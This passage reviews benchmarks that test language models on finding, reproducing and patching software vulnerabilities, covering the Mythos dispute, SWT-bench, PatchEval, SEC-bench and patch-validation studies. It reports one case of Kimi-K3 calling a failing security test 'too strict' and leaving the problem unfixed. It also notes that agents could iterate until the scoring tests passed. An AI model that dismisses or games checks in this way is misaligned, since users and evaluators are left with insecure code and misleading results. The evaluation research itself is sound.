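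Fort then used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, to scan the entire kernel of the FreeBSD operating system. The scan covered about 35,000 files and took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and Fort used coding assistants to examine the 30 to 40 that ranked highest. He writes that "a number of these" were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. This work, a scan of OpenBSD and the benchmark runs cost under $100 in total.

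This is much better evidence than the function test, because nobody told the model where to look and the bugs were new. A scanner that reads every file will reach the flawed one, so the hard part is picking the real flaws out of a long list of alarms. Even one false alarm per hundred files would produce 350 across the kernel. Fort doesn't report how many of the top 30 to 40 findings were false, or whether the flaw that Mythos found would have ranked among them. If it ranked lower, someone who reviewed only those findings would miss it.

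*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that Fort also doesn't report the scanner rediscovering the OpenBSD flaw. When he tried the scanner on 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found earlier, it reliably detected only a handful. Fort acknowledges that such a simple scanner would probably miss most of them. The FreeBSD flaw seems to have been an easy case. Anthropic had described it as "relatively straightforward" and the OpenBSD one as "quite subtle".

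### Searching as against recognising

*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog "I've done some things", separates the two skills more directly. It uses nine flaws that Anthropic credits to Mythos and that became public after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus first had to recognise each flaw when pointed to it, and several other models could too. The blogger then gave each model the right file, basic tools and access to the rest of the project, without saying what to look for.

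The best models, including GPT-5.5 and the much cheaper MiMo, found four of the nine flaws. A small Gemma 4 model also found four, but it had extra attempts because its software kept crashing. Even the best models therefore missed more than half the flaws when searching a single known file, although a strong model could recognise those flaws on request. The blogger had expected better results and wrote, "I underestimated how hard these bugs would be to find."

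The test included only flaws that Opus could recognise, so it can't show what share of Mythos's discoveries other models would recognise. With only nine flaws and one run each, a score of four is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The models also had internet access and could have looked up the answers, though the blogger saw no sign that they did.

The same selection problem favors Mythos, because it found all nine flaws and so would score nine out of nine by definition, however many attempts it had needed. AISLE, Semgrep and the blogger did not run Mythos on these tests. A fair comparison would give Mythos and the other models the same files, tools and number of attempts, and would include flaws that Mythos had missed.

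### How much better was Mythos at searching?

By June there was more evidence from companies with access to Mythos, but it didn't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that reported flaws rose sharply at organisations that used the model, but so did spending on finding them, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic alone. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Epoch AI therefore judged it unclear how much better Mythos was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It saw clearer evidence that Mythos raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

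Mythos's results on curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, are evidence against a large jump. Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. But those tools had already searched the code, so Mythos had fewer flaws left to find. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports, however, that XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos, found the model substantially better than its predecessors at identifying possible flaws, especially when it could read the source code.

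Epoch AI also wrote that no existing benchmark for finding flaws in source code still had room for higher scores, which is too strong. The agents in Li, Jiang and colleagues' project-scale study missed many known flaws, though that study didn't include Mythos.

Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (25 August 2026) compared other models directly with Mythos on four codebases. These contained 144 confirmed flaws of one kind, where a web application lets users open other people's records without checking permission. Mythos found 20 of the 144 (13.9%), and 80% of its reports were correct. All but two of the other models and settings in the main comparison found more. Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 38.2% of the flaws, and 76.5% of its reports were correct.

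Like AISLE's result, this one is easy to overinterpret. Semgrep tested for missing permission checks, which have little in common with the memory errors that made Mythos famous, and it used a different method to match Mythos's reports to the known flaws. Semgrep could also run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models had a standard prompt. When Semgrep ran GPT-5.6 Sol in three harnesses, the model's recall varied 6.5-fold, and in one of them it found fewer flaws than Mythos.

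## How are models asked to debug code and write tests for a flaw?

The models in the Mythos dispute mostly described flaws in words, and someone had to judge whether each description was right. A test is a more reliable check because anyone can run it. In some benchmarks, a model therefore has to write a test that exposes a flaw, or use a failing test to find and repair the fault.

### What the test has to do

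A test for a flaw must fail on the vulnerable code and pass on the repaired code. The test suggested earlier for `greet`, which calls it with a 40-character name under a memory checker, does both. A memory checker stops a program that writes outside the memory set aside for it, so it stops the original function but not the repaired one.

Running a test on both versions can give four results:

| Original `greet` | Repaired `greet` | Example of such a test |
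|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Use a 40-character name under a memory checker |
| Passes | Passes | Greet "Alice" and compare the printed line |
| Fails | Fails | Misspell the function's name, so that the test doesn't compile |
| Usually passes | Fails | Expect a 24-character name to appear in full, with no memory checker |

A test that fails on the original code and passes on the repair can still fail for the wrong reason. Suppose such a test expects `greet` to cut a 40-character name to 23 characters. It would also fail on an equally safe repair that makes room for the whole name, so it mostly checks for one developer's choice of fix rather than for the overflow.

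Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *PoC-Gym*, found a related problem when a language model wrote demonstrations of 20 Java CVEs. Many of the demonstrations appeared to work when run but never reached the flaw. Such demonstrations often signal success by printing a message or creating a file, and the researchers warn that they can do either without triggering the flaw.

### Unit tests and coverage

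An ordinary unit test checks that code does what its users want. One prompt in *SecureForge* (2026) is for writing tests of normal uses and edge cases, and it includes the instruction "Do NOT test for security vulnerabilities". In CWEval, the benchmark used in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), each of the 119 programming tasks has a functional test suite for the intended behaviour and a separate security test for one kind of weakness.

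*How Can ChatGPT Support Human Security Testers* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a test from the cryptography library Bouncy Castle as an example. Two versions of the library could accept a wrong password. The test first checks that the library accepts the right password, which the flawed versions also do. It then checks that the library rejects a wrong password, and only this second check exposes the flaw.

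Developers often measure a set of tests by its coverage, the share of the code's lines that the tests execute. Two tests of `greet`, one with a short name and one with a null pointer, execute every line and take both branches. Coverage is 100%, yet both tests pass on the flawed function because coverage doesn't measure whether `strcpy` ran with a name long enough to overflow the buffer. Even a test with a long name can pass without a memory checker, since the overflow may overwrite memory without crashing the program.

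### Finding and explaining a fault

In debugging benchmarks, a model may have to find the faulty line from a failing test, explain the cause, or repair the code and try again after seeing the test's output. Finding the line is easy for `greet` because the memory checker's report points directly to line 8. It is harder when a program crashes far from the original mistake.

In *Can LLMs Find Bugs in Code?*, Mhatre, Nader and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and LLaMA 4 on bugs in C++ and Python. In one prompt for simple snippets, they asked for all errors and the lines where they occur. For harder bugs, they added related code and asked follow-up questions about any function or line the model had mentioned. If the model found nothing useful, they described a failing test. In an example from NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, the test makes an array read-only and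 checks that trying to fill it raises an error.

The researchers graded the answers on a five-step scale: no detection, a minimal or speculative hint, partial detection, near-complete detection and complete detection.

All three models did well on seven beginners' bugs in C++. One was an unchecked copy into a fixed-size buffer, the same mistake as in `greet`. ChatGPT-4 pointed to the right line but only partly explained the problem. The models did worse on 12 harder items, most of them from OpenSSL, NumPy and Pandas, a Python library for data tables. All three clearly identified the bug in only two of these. In one Pandas bug, they all identified that the library built a table's index incorrectly, but none proposed the small change the developers had made. A different change might also have worked.

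The size and complexity of real software don't fully explain the gap. All three models got the lowest grade on only one item, a short exercise about arranging numbers in a spiral. The study can't measure how often the models raise false alarms, because every item had a bug. Each model got a single grade per bug, so the grades don't show how much the failing test helped. Many of the harder bugs were unrelated to security.

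### Repairing code with feedback from tests

When a model repairs code with feedback, the harness runs tests after each change and shows the model the results before its next attempt. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, tried this on course-management websites that ChatGPT had written in PHP, JavaScript and Python. The design comes from Cheng's earlier *Detect-Repair-Verify for Securing LLM-Generated Code* (2026). Functional tests check the website's features, and security tests try to trigger particular flaws. A repair counts only if the functional tests pass and the security tests no longer trigger the flaws.

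The table adds up the results for the three languages. ChatGPT-5 did all the repairs except those in the last row.

| What the model had to repair | Cases | Succeeded in the first round | Succeeded within four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Code for one group of features | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| One flaw in known files | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| One flaw in known files (GLM-5) | 20 | 18 | 20 |

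Cheng concludes that repair becomes more reliable as its scope narrows. But for the cases in the last two rows, the model also received a description of the flaw and the test that triggers it, while in the other cases it had to find the flaws itself. The higher scores therefore reflect this extra help as well as the smaller amount of code.

The PHP project shows why security tests need functional tests beside them. From the second round on, the security tests no longer triggered any flaw, but the functional pass rate was zero, and a website that doesn't work can easily look secure. The Python project's success is also doubtful, because a security test that stops on an error doesn't show that the flaw is gone. The project's second and third rounds both have a note of errors in the security tests. Their scores are identical, yet Cheng counts only the third as a success.

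Feedback also helps only if the model acts on it. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts examined 120 failed attempts by six models to write secure code. When Kimi-K3's own tests revealed a security problem, the model reasoned that "the test is too strict" and did not fix it.

### Writing security tests for existing programs

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write tests for Java applications that depend on a library with a known flaw. Each test had to call one of the application's own methods and expose the library's flaw through it. GPT-4 succeeded for 24 of 49 applications in the revised version of the paper. The first version reported 24 of 55, according to *A Survey on Large Language Model (LLM) Security and Privacy* (2023).

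This task addresses part of the missing-context problem in snippet tests. A test that calls `greet` directly shows only that the function mishandles long names, while a test that starts from one of the program's public methods also shows that a long name can reach `greet` from there.

But GPT-4 was largely adapting an existing test to a new program. The prompt named the vulnerable library function and the application method that used it, and included the library's own test for the flaw. When the prompt left out that test, none of GPT-4's tests exposed a flaw.

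Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability-Triggering Test Case Generation from Third-Party Libraries*, had more success with the VulEUT tool. It first traces whether outside input can reach the flawed library code unchanged, and prompts ChatGPT to write a test only if it can. Of 292 tests, 229 (78%) confirmed the flaw, covering 56 of 70 projects. Because VulEUT filters out the other cases, this rate is hard to compare with GPT-4's. To avoid false successes, the tests also check that the flawed code ran, that the conditions for the flaw held, and that the program then misbehaved as expected.

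By 2026, an agent could run its own test and revise it. In *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software*, Kanchi, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave Codex an example test and up to five rounds of revision. Codex wrote 152 tests for 33 pairs of applications and libraries. Of these, 141 compiled but only 84 (55%) exposed the flaw, so most of the failed tests did compile. GPT-5.1 also judged whether each test had worked, but it was right for only 103 tests, so a benchmark that relied on its judgment would misjudge more than a quarter of them.

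Tests can also check a model's verdicts. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python*, Wang, Chen and Wang (2025) asked GPT-4 to look for command injection flaws in 190 functions from six popular projects. It flagged 100 functions, and the tests it wrote confirmed flaws in 67. The researchers counted another 31 as false alarms, though a badly written test can also miss a real flaw. The tests for the remaining two could not run, and some of the others ran only after the researchers edited them by hand. The tests called each function directly, so an attacker might not be able to reach even a confirmed flaw.

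### Before and after the fix

General software benchmarks apply the fail-then-pass rule most strictly. In SWT-bench, a model gets a bug report and the code before the fix, and must write a test that reproduces the bug. The benchmark then runs the test before and after the developers' fix, which the model doesn't see. SWT-bench Lite has 276 tasks and the similar TDD-Bench Verified has 449, according to *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025). Both support only Python, according to *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026). Their tasks are ordinary software issues, not a selection of security flaws.

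*Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, September 2026) extended the format to eight languages. A model succeeds if at least one of its tests fails before the fix and passes after it, and none fails after the fix. The table shows five of the 12 combinations of model and agent software tested on 340 tasks.

| Model and agent software | A test fails before the fix | A test also passes after it | Full success | Full success, C++ only |
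|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 89.1% | 79.4% | 65.3% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, MOpenHands | 85.3% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 84.1% | 69.1% | 56.5% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MOpenHands | 83.8% | 64.7% | 55.3% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MSWE-agent | 25.6% | 13.8% | 11.8% | 2.5% |

Claude Opus 5 would score 89% if the benchmark ran its tests only on the original code. Running them on the fixed code as well lowers the score to 65%, because many of the tests fail there too. In one task, the test needed to control the current date, which the bug report didn't mention. In another, the agent wrote a test that reproduced the bug, then revised it to meet the project's style rules, and the revised test no longer checked the intended behaviour.

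These results also show that executing some of the lines changed by a fix does not guarantee success. In the tasks where Claude Opus 5 failed, its tests still executed an average of 37% of those lines, compared with 59% in the tasks where it succeeded.

The agent software mattered as much as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded almost five times as often with MOpenHands as with MSWE-agent. The low C++ scores are weak evidence of a security problem with languages prone to memory errors. Each score comes from only 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 reached 70% on C, which is also prone to these errors.

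*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) examines 435 failed tests written by two tools, each using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. About 28% failed because of errors in the test environment and 23% because they used a library incorrectly. Another 13% checked the wrong result. Only 4% failed because the model misunderstood the requirements in the bug report. A low score can therefore mean that a model had trouble running the project, even if it understood the bug.

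With GPT-5-mini, the general-purpose agent OpenHands solved 62.4% of the tasks and AssertFlip solved 45.5%. AssertFlip has the model write a test that passes on the buggy code, then reverses the expected result. 17% of AssertFlip's tests were invalid, compared with 39% for OpenHands, but AssertFlip produced far fewer tests overall.

Hints about the earlier mistake fixed 7 of 11 failed AssertFlip tests. They worked for all five tests with a wrong input or expected result, but for only two of the six that misused a library.

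### Why security benchmarks rarely score this step

A test written by a model has to run, so the benchmark must supply a working program in both flawed and repaired versions, which a dataset of separate functions can't provide. TOSSS (Damie et al.) notes that custom unit tests take substantial expert effort to design and maintain.

Developers' own security tests are scarce too. Zhang and colleagues dropped 427 of 628 recorded library flaws because those flaws lacked a suitable test. *A Match Made in Heaven?* (2025) cites a flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ that developers fixed in three commits without adding any tests. Developers sometimes leave out tests on purpose. In *An Exploratory Study on Regression Vulnerabilities* (2022), a Mozilla developer said that adding a test for a vulnerability "will paint a target on the change".

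A benchmark can grade a model's test without a developer's test, as long as it can run both the flawed and fixed versions of the program. Some security datasets already include both. Vul4J, a collection of Java flaws, also has tests that fail on the flawed version and pass on the fixed one. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) uses these tests to grade models' patches, but the same programs could be used to grade tests that models write.

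*SEC-bench* (2025) comes close to this format because it scores models on demonstrating a known flaw separately from patching it. The model receives a description of the flaw, a memory checker's report and the code, and must produce a proof of concept, which only has to trigger the flaw. A test must also define what the repaired program should do.

If a benchmark doesn't ask for tests, a model can get credit for a correct guess. Requiring a test for each reported flaw, one that fails before the fix and passes after it, would stop a model from getting credit by calling every function vulnerable. It would also penalise a model that recognised a real flaw but couldn't get the program to run, so the benchmark would need to report detection and test writing separately.

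## How are models asked to patch a flaw, and what do they score?

In a patching test, the model must rewrite flawed code so that it is safe and still works. Scores published since 2025 range from about 5% to 97%. Better models account for only part of that range, and much also depends on what information the model gets about the flaw beforehand and how the benchmark checks the patch.

### What the model gets

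In the smallest version of the task, the model gets one function and is told that it has a flaw. For `greet`, the model would get the ten lines and have to return them with a safe line 8. A benchmark can make this easier by naming the flaw's type, CWE-120, or by marking line 8. It can also supply the memory checker's crash report, which lists the function where the program stopped and the calls that led there. In the largest version, an agent gets the whole project, a description of the flaw and tools for searching, editing and running the code, and has to find `greet` on its own.

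Every item in these tests has a flaw, so patching scores say little about false alarms.

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much each kind of help affects a model's score. Their benchmark, *PATCHEVAL*, has 1,000 CVEs from 2015 to 2025 in Go, JavaScript and Python, and 230 of these come with a runnable program and tests to check the patch. In the standard setting, the model has one attempt and is given the vulnerable function, the flaw's description and type, and an example of how developers fixed an earlier flaw of the same type. The table shows how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did when the researchers changed this setting.

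| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received | Flaws repaired, out of 230 |
|---|---|
| Standard setting | 52 |
| No description, type or example | 29 |
| Standard setting, with the exact lines marked | 62 |
| Standard setting, with a line up to five lines away marked | 51 |
| Standard setting, with a line further away marked | 49 |
| Standard setting, with up to five rounds of test results | 122 |

Providing facts about the flaw nearly doubled the score. Marking the exact lines led to ten more repairs, but a mark a few lines off did not help. The exact lines are the ones the developers changed, so marking them hints at the form of the fix as well as showing the flaw's location.

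Test results helped most, and with ten rounds the model reached 134 repairs. But the same tests were used for scoring, so the model could keep changing its patch until it passed. A developer who has just received a report of a flaw may have no such test.

The agents, all using Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse when they had to find the flaw themselves. SWE-agent, a research agent for repairing software, made 53 repairs when told which function was vulnerable and 32 when not told. Its average cost per flaw rose from $1.13 to $2.39. OpenHands fell from 49 repairs to 43, and Claude Code from 43 to 29.

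*EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a crash report usually shows where to fix a buffer overflow, but usually not where to fix a flaw in which the program uses memory it has already released.

### How benchmarks check a patch

The weakest check compares the model's patch with the developers' own fix, either by requiring identical text or by scoring their similarity. Suppose the developers of `greet` chose `snprintf`. A similarity score could easily be higher for a patch that uses `strncpy` than for one that returns early when the name is too long, because the `strncpy` patch changes the same line in almost the same way. But `strncpy` can leave the string without its null terminator, while the early return is safe.

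Results on SEC-bench, which has 300 patching tasks in C and C++, show how many patches this check could reject. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *PatchBench* that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the crash in 97.3% of these tasks, but only 22.0% of its patches closely resembled the developers' fix. They treat close resemblance as a warning sign because the model may have memorized the fix.

A benchmark can instead use a second language model to judge the patch. In *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a small judge model for their benchmark, CoV-Eval. Its judgments matched those of human experts on 77.9% of repairs, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o. The main weakness of a judge model is that it doesn't run the code. Wei and colleagues describe one that approved a patch for Grafana, a monitoring program, although the patch didn't compile.

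Wei and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge patches from three models, and the verdicts matched the test results 76% to 81% of the time. They consider this good enough when speed matters more than precision. But the tests had rejected 77% to 81% of the patches, so a judge that rejected every patch would have agreed with them about as often. Both judges also ranked Gemini's patches last among the three models, while the tests ranked them first. (The tests had faults of their own, which the maintainers later corrected.)

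Static analysis tools can check a patched function automatically, but they miss flaws that their rules don't cover. In Mou and colleagues' comparison, CodeQL's results matched the experts' judgments on only 55.8% of repairs. The share of repairs it rated as safe was 36 percentage points higher than the experts' share, so a benchmark that relied on it would have reported scores that were much too high.

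Stronger checks run the patched program, ideally with both security tests and functional tests. In PatchEval's standard setting, 53 of DeepSeek-V3's patches passed the security test, but 12 of those failed the functional tests. *Vul4Py* (2026), a newer benchmark for Python, also uses both kinds of test.

Some benchmarks test a patch by rerunning the proof of concept that first demonstrated the flaw. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *VulnRepairEval* that this is stricter than an ordinary security test because a complete, realistic attack has to fail. However, the rerun alone doesn't show that the program still works, and a patch can pass any of these checks without fixing the cause of the flaw.

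### Repairs from a function or a file

CoV-Eval has 477 vulnerable programs in C and Python, all written by an early OpenAI model. The tested model receives a program and the type of flaw to repair. Claude 3 Sonnet did best, with 66.3% of its repairs judged safe, and the weakest of the 20 models scored 23.7%. The judge checks only for the flaw, so a repair can count as successful even if the program no longer works as intended.

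*Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* used a stricter check on Java functions from Vul4J. The researchers told each model that the function contained a vulnerability, without naming the type, and asked for the repaired function. They put each answer back into its project, rebuilt the project and ran the security tests for that flaw. Each of the 14 models had one attempt. The best, Mistral's 8x7B model, repaired 7 of the 15 real flaws, and all 14 models together repaired 8.

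One of the unrepaired flaws was in Batik, an image library. Fixing it required changing the code and moving to a newer version of a library named in the build file. None of the models made both changes, and a model given only the function cannot edit the build file. Context missing from a snippet can therefore make some flaws impossible to repair as well as to detect.

The study also included 41 artificial flaws, which two of its researchers and their colleagues had made in earlier work by altering repaired code until the original failure came back. The best model repaired 8 of these, and all the models together repaired 10. The researchers took this as a sign that models struggle to apply what they know to unfamiliar variants. But 17 of the 41 are variants of two CVEs, and no model repaired any of them, so two hard cases account for much of the gap. The set of real flaws is also small, but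 a much larger version of the experiment is now possible with Vul4J+, which has 106 flaws with suitable tests and supplied the examples for *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026).

VulnRepairEval gives the model each vulnerable file in full, so the model has to find the flaw before repairing it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues started with 449 Python CVEs but kept only 23, each with a proof of concept they could run. The best of 12 models repaired 5 of the 23 (22%), and the average was about 7%. Most failed attempts changed the wrong place in the code. Others failed because the model didn't write its changes in the required format, a skill separate from security knowledge. Telling the models the type of flaw helped only slightly.

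With 23 items, a score of 5 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 40%.

### Repairs in a whole project

Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025) gave SWE-agent whole projects from *CVE-Bench*, a set of 509 CVEs in Python, Java, JavaScript and PHP, and varied how much detail the flaw report gave. With GPT-4, the agent fixed 14.1% of the Python flaws from a description alone, 17.8% when it also had the file name, and 21% when it had the function's name as well. It most often failed because it couldn't find the flaw when it had only a description, and because its patches failed the tests when it had the function's name.

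The PatchEval results fit this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the 21% represents 15 repairs, about five more than with the description alone. The published figures for the four languages are also inconsistent, since the repair counts and success rates together imply about 1,450 tasks, nearly three times the number of CVEs.

Meta built AutoPatchBench from 136 flaws that fuzzing had found in C and C++ projects. Fuzzing runs a program on many semi-random inputs until one makes it crash. Meta tested a simple patch generator on 113 of the easier cases, in which the cause lies in a single function. The generator collects the functions named in the crash report and asks a model to rewrite one of them. It then rebuilds the program and reruns the input that caused the crash. If the program still crashes, the model gets the error message and tries again.

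Each model stopped the crash in about 60% of cases. Meta then fuzzed each patched program for ten minutes and compared its internal state with that of the developers' repaired version. Only 5% to 11% of the flaws had a patch that passed every check. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 61.1% to 5.3%.

In Meta's manual review, security experts examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the fuzzing. They accepted 5, while the automatic comparison of internal states had accepted those 5 and 7 others, so even the model's low score was too high. The comparison could also reject a sound patch that works differently from the developers' fix, though this did not happen in the review.

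Scores were much higher on *BountyBench*, which Zhang, Ji and colleagues published in May 2025. It has 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, and each flaw had earned its finder a reward. The agent gets the codebase and a running copy of the system. A patch counts if the original attack no longer works and the system passes checks of its normal functions. Codex repaired 90% of the flaws and Claude Code 87.5%, a difference of one flaw. The researchers' own agents, which used several models, repaired 45% to 60%.

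Some of these repairs are short. For example, a platform for AI developers let users delete other people's projects, and a successful patch added one condition to a database command. Short repairs may partly explain the high scores, but the researchers didn't run the same agents on harder flaws under the same conditions.

### PatchEval and its revised tests

SWE-agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result in PatchEval's original single-attempt test, repairing 53 of 230 flaws (23%). The 13 models and agents in the main comparison repaired 98 different flaws between them, but only five were repaired by all 13. On average, they repaired 32.5% of the flaws that developers had fixed by changing one to five lines, and 7.7% of those that developers had fixed by changing more than 20. None repaired any of the seven flaws whose developer fix changed more than two files.

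Faulty tests caused some of the low scores. According to PatchEval's page, *A New Benchmark for Evaluating LLMs / Agents on Patching Real-World Vulnerabilities* (2026), some security tests came from the software projects' own regression tests and depended too closely on one particular fix, like the test that expects `greet` to cut a long name to 23 characters. In July 2026 the maintainers released PatchEval-Verified, a revised version of the 230 test environments.

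The maintainers rewrote these tests to accept any repair that removes the flaw. They also made the security checks stricter, so even the developers' original fix may now fail some of them.

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol has the best score listed for the revised version, 193 of 230 (83.9%). Codex repaired 187 with GPT-5.5 and 185 with the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The lowest score listed is 144, for Qwen3.7 Plus in OpenCode, an open-source programming agent.

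The rise from 53 to 193 reflects both better models and better tests. The maintainers' list can't separate the two effects because it includes none of the models from the 2025 study. The rise also understates the change in one respect, because the 53 repairs came from an agent that was given the vulnerable function, while the 2026 agents had to find it. The best single-attempt result without the location in 2025 was 43.

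The published test environments also contain a copy of the developers' fix. The project's page says that the prompt leaves out reference information about the fix and that nobody should use that information to make a repair. It doesn't say whether the agents could open the file containing the fix.

Shi and colleagues reported higher scores in October 2026. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, their EviRepair system repaired 205 of the 230 flaws (89.1%). Before the system writes a patch, some of its agents trace how outside input reaches the flaw, build a test that reproduces it, and work out which inputs the program should reject. Another agent checks that their findings agree. A final reviewer then checks the patch.

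Most of that score came from the model and an ordinary agent, since OpenCode made 202 repairs with the same model. The extra checking helped weaker models more. With Qwen3.8-27B, EviRepair made 173 repairs and OpenCode made 154. Shi and colleagues don't say whether they used the revised tests, so their scores may not be comparable with the maintainers' list. OpenCode with GLM-5.2 made 140 repairs in their run, compared with 154 on that list.

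### Why the scores don't form a ranking

The table gives the best score for each benchmark in the settings described above, leaving out runs in which the model saw the results of PatchEval's own tests.

| Benchmark | What the model gets | How the benchmark checks the patch | Best known score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoV-Eval | A short program and the type of flaw | Judge model | 66.3% |
| Vul4J, real flaws | One Java function | Security tests | 7 of 15 (47%) |
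| VulnRepairEval | Vulnerable Python files | Rerun of the PoC | 5 of 23 (22%) |
| CVE-Bench, Python | Project, description, file and function names | Tests based on the known attack | 21% |
| AutoPatchBench, easier cases | Crash report and the functions it names | Rerun of the crash, fuzzing, comparison with the developers' version | About 11% |
| BountyBench | Codebase and running system | Rerun of the attack, checks of normal functions | 90% |
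| SEC-bench | Project, crash report and PoC | Rerun of the PoC | 97.3% |
| PatchEval, original tests | Function, description, type and example | Security and functional tests | 53 of 230 (23%) |
| PatchEval-Verified | Project and description | Revised tests | 193 of 230 (83.9%) |
| PatchEval, October 2026 | Project and description | Hidden tests, version not stated | 205 of 230 (89.1%) |

These scores come from different models, some released years apart, so they don't show that SEC-bench is the easiest of these benchmarks or that AutoPatchBench is the hardest. Age doesn't explain all the differences, though, since BountyBench's 90% is six months older than PatchEval's 23%.

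The software around the model can also change a score by as much as the gap between two rows. Shi and colleagues ran GLM-5.2 in three systems on SEC-bench, with the same tasks and tests. The model repaired 62% of the flaws with Codex, 77% with OpenCode and 94% with EviRepair. In the original PatchEval study, DeepSeek-R1 repaired 45 flaws with SWE-agent but only 6 with Claude Code, where 218 of its 224 failed runs exceeded the 30-minute limit.

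PatchEval's 230 flaws are those for which the researchers could get a working security test within two hours each, and VulnRepairEval's 23 are those with a working proof of concept. Flaws that are hard to reproduce are probably missing from both, and nobody knows how well models would repair them.

Two scores on PatchEval can measure different things. *ExploreRepair* (2026) found that only 176 of the 230 flaws have both a security test and functional tests, and used 169 of those. A patch for some of the other flaws may therefore count as a success without any check that the program still works. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) used all 230 flaws from the revised version but didn't let its agent run code. Its agent also received each flaw's CVE number, which could help a model recall the published fix.

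## Does a patch that passes the tests fix the flaw?

A patch can stop the known crash without fixing the flaw. Suppose the input that crashed `greet` was a 40-character name. A patch that returns early when a name has exactly 40 characters would stop that crash, but a 41-character name would still overflow the buffer.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, Northwestern University, 2026) measures how many patches that stop a crash also pass the tests developers wrote for their own fix. It uses 112 past security bugs (25 in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust) from 84 open-source projects.

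### What each check can catch

Le and colleagues ran four checks on every patch. The table shows what each check catches and a bad repair of `greet` that could still pass it.

| Check | What it catches | Bad patch for `greet` that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Build | Code that doesn't compile | The original function, unchanged |
| Proof of concept (PoC) | A crash on the known input | Return early if the name has exactly 40 characters |
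| Regression tests | Damage to behaviour that the project already tested | Refuse all names over ten characters, if the old tests use only short names |
| Developer's test | Behaviour that differs from what the developers specified with their fix | Any patch that goes wrong only on inputs the test doesn't try |

Regression tests existed before the fix and seldom cover the case that went wrong, because developers would probably have noticed the flaw earlier if they did. The developer's test, written for this particular flaw, fills part of this gap. Le and colleagues copied it from the fix commit and ran it only after the agent had finished. They excluded bugs whose fix came without a new test. They also ran each PoC ten times because some crashes don't happen every time.

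### Two patches for PHP's range function

The study's main example is a bug in `range`, a list-making function in the programming language PHP. `range(1, 4)` gives the numbers from 1 to 4, and `range('a', 'd')` gives the letters from a to d. To check whether both arguments were text, the function added the code numbers of their types. The code for text is 6, so the function took a sum of 12 to mean that both were text, but the codes 5 and 7 also add up to 12. Given a pair of arguments with those codes, `range` read a number as if it were text, and PHP crashed.

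PHP's developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each argument, which sends mixed pairs to the part of the function that handles numbers. A second patch keeps the faulty sum but raises an error, just before the function reads the text, if either argument isn't text. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with two of the same researchers, attributes this second patch to an automated repair tool.

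Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's regression tests. The developers' test calls `range(9.9, '0')`, which should return ten numbers, from 9.9 down to 0.9, because PHP is meant to convert the text `'0'` to a number. The developers' patch returns this list, but the other patch raises an error and fails the test.

The failing patch is wrong, but it does prevent the unsafe read. A patch can therefore fail a developer's test either because the flaw is still there or because the repair broke something else, and the study's scores don't separate the two. Le and colleagues call a fix that stops the PoC but breaks part of a feature "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That seems too harsh for this patch, since an error message is safer than a crash.

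### Three Claude models

Le and colleagues ran three Anthropic models on all 112 bugs, using OpenCode as the agent software. Each model received the bug report and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the proof of concept (PoC).

| Model | Crash stopped | Regression tests passed | Developer's test passed | Crash-stopping patches that failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
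| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

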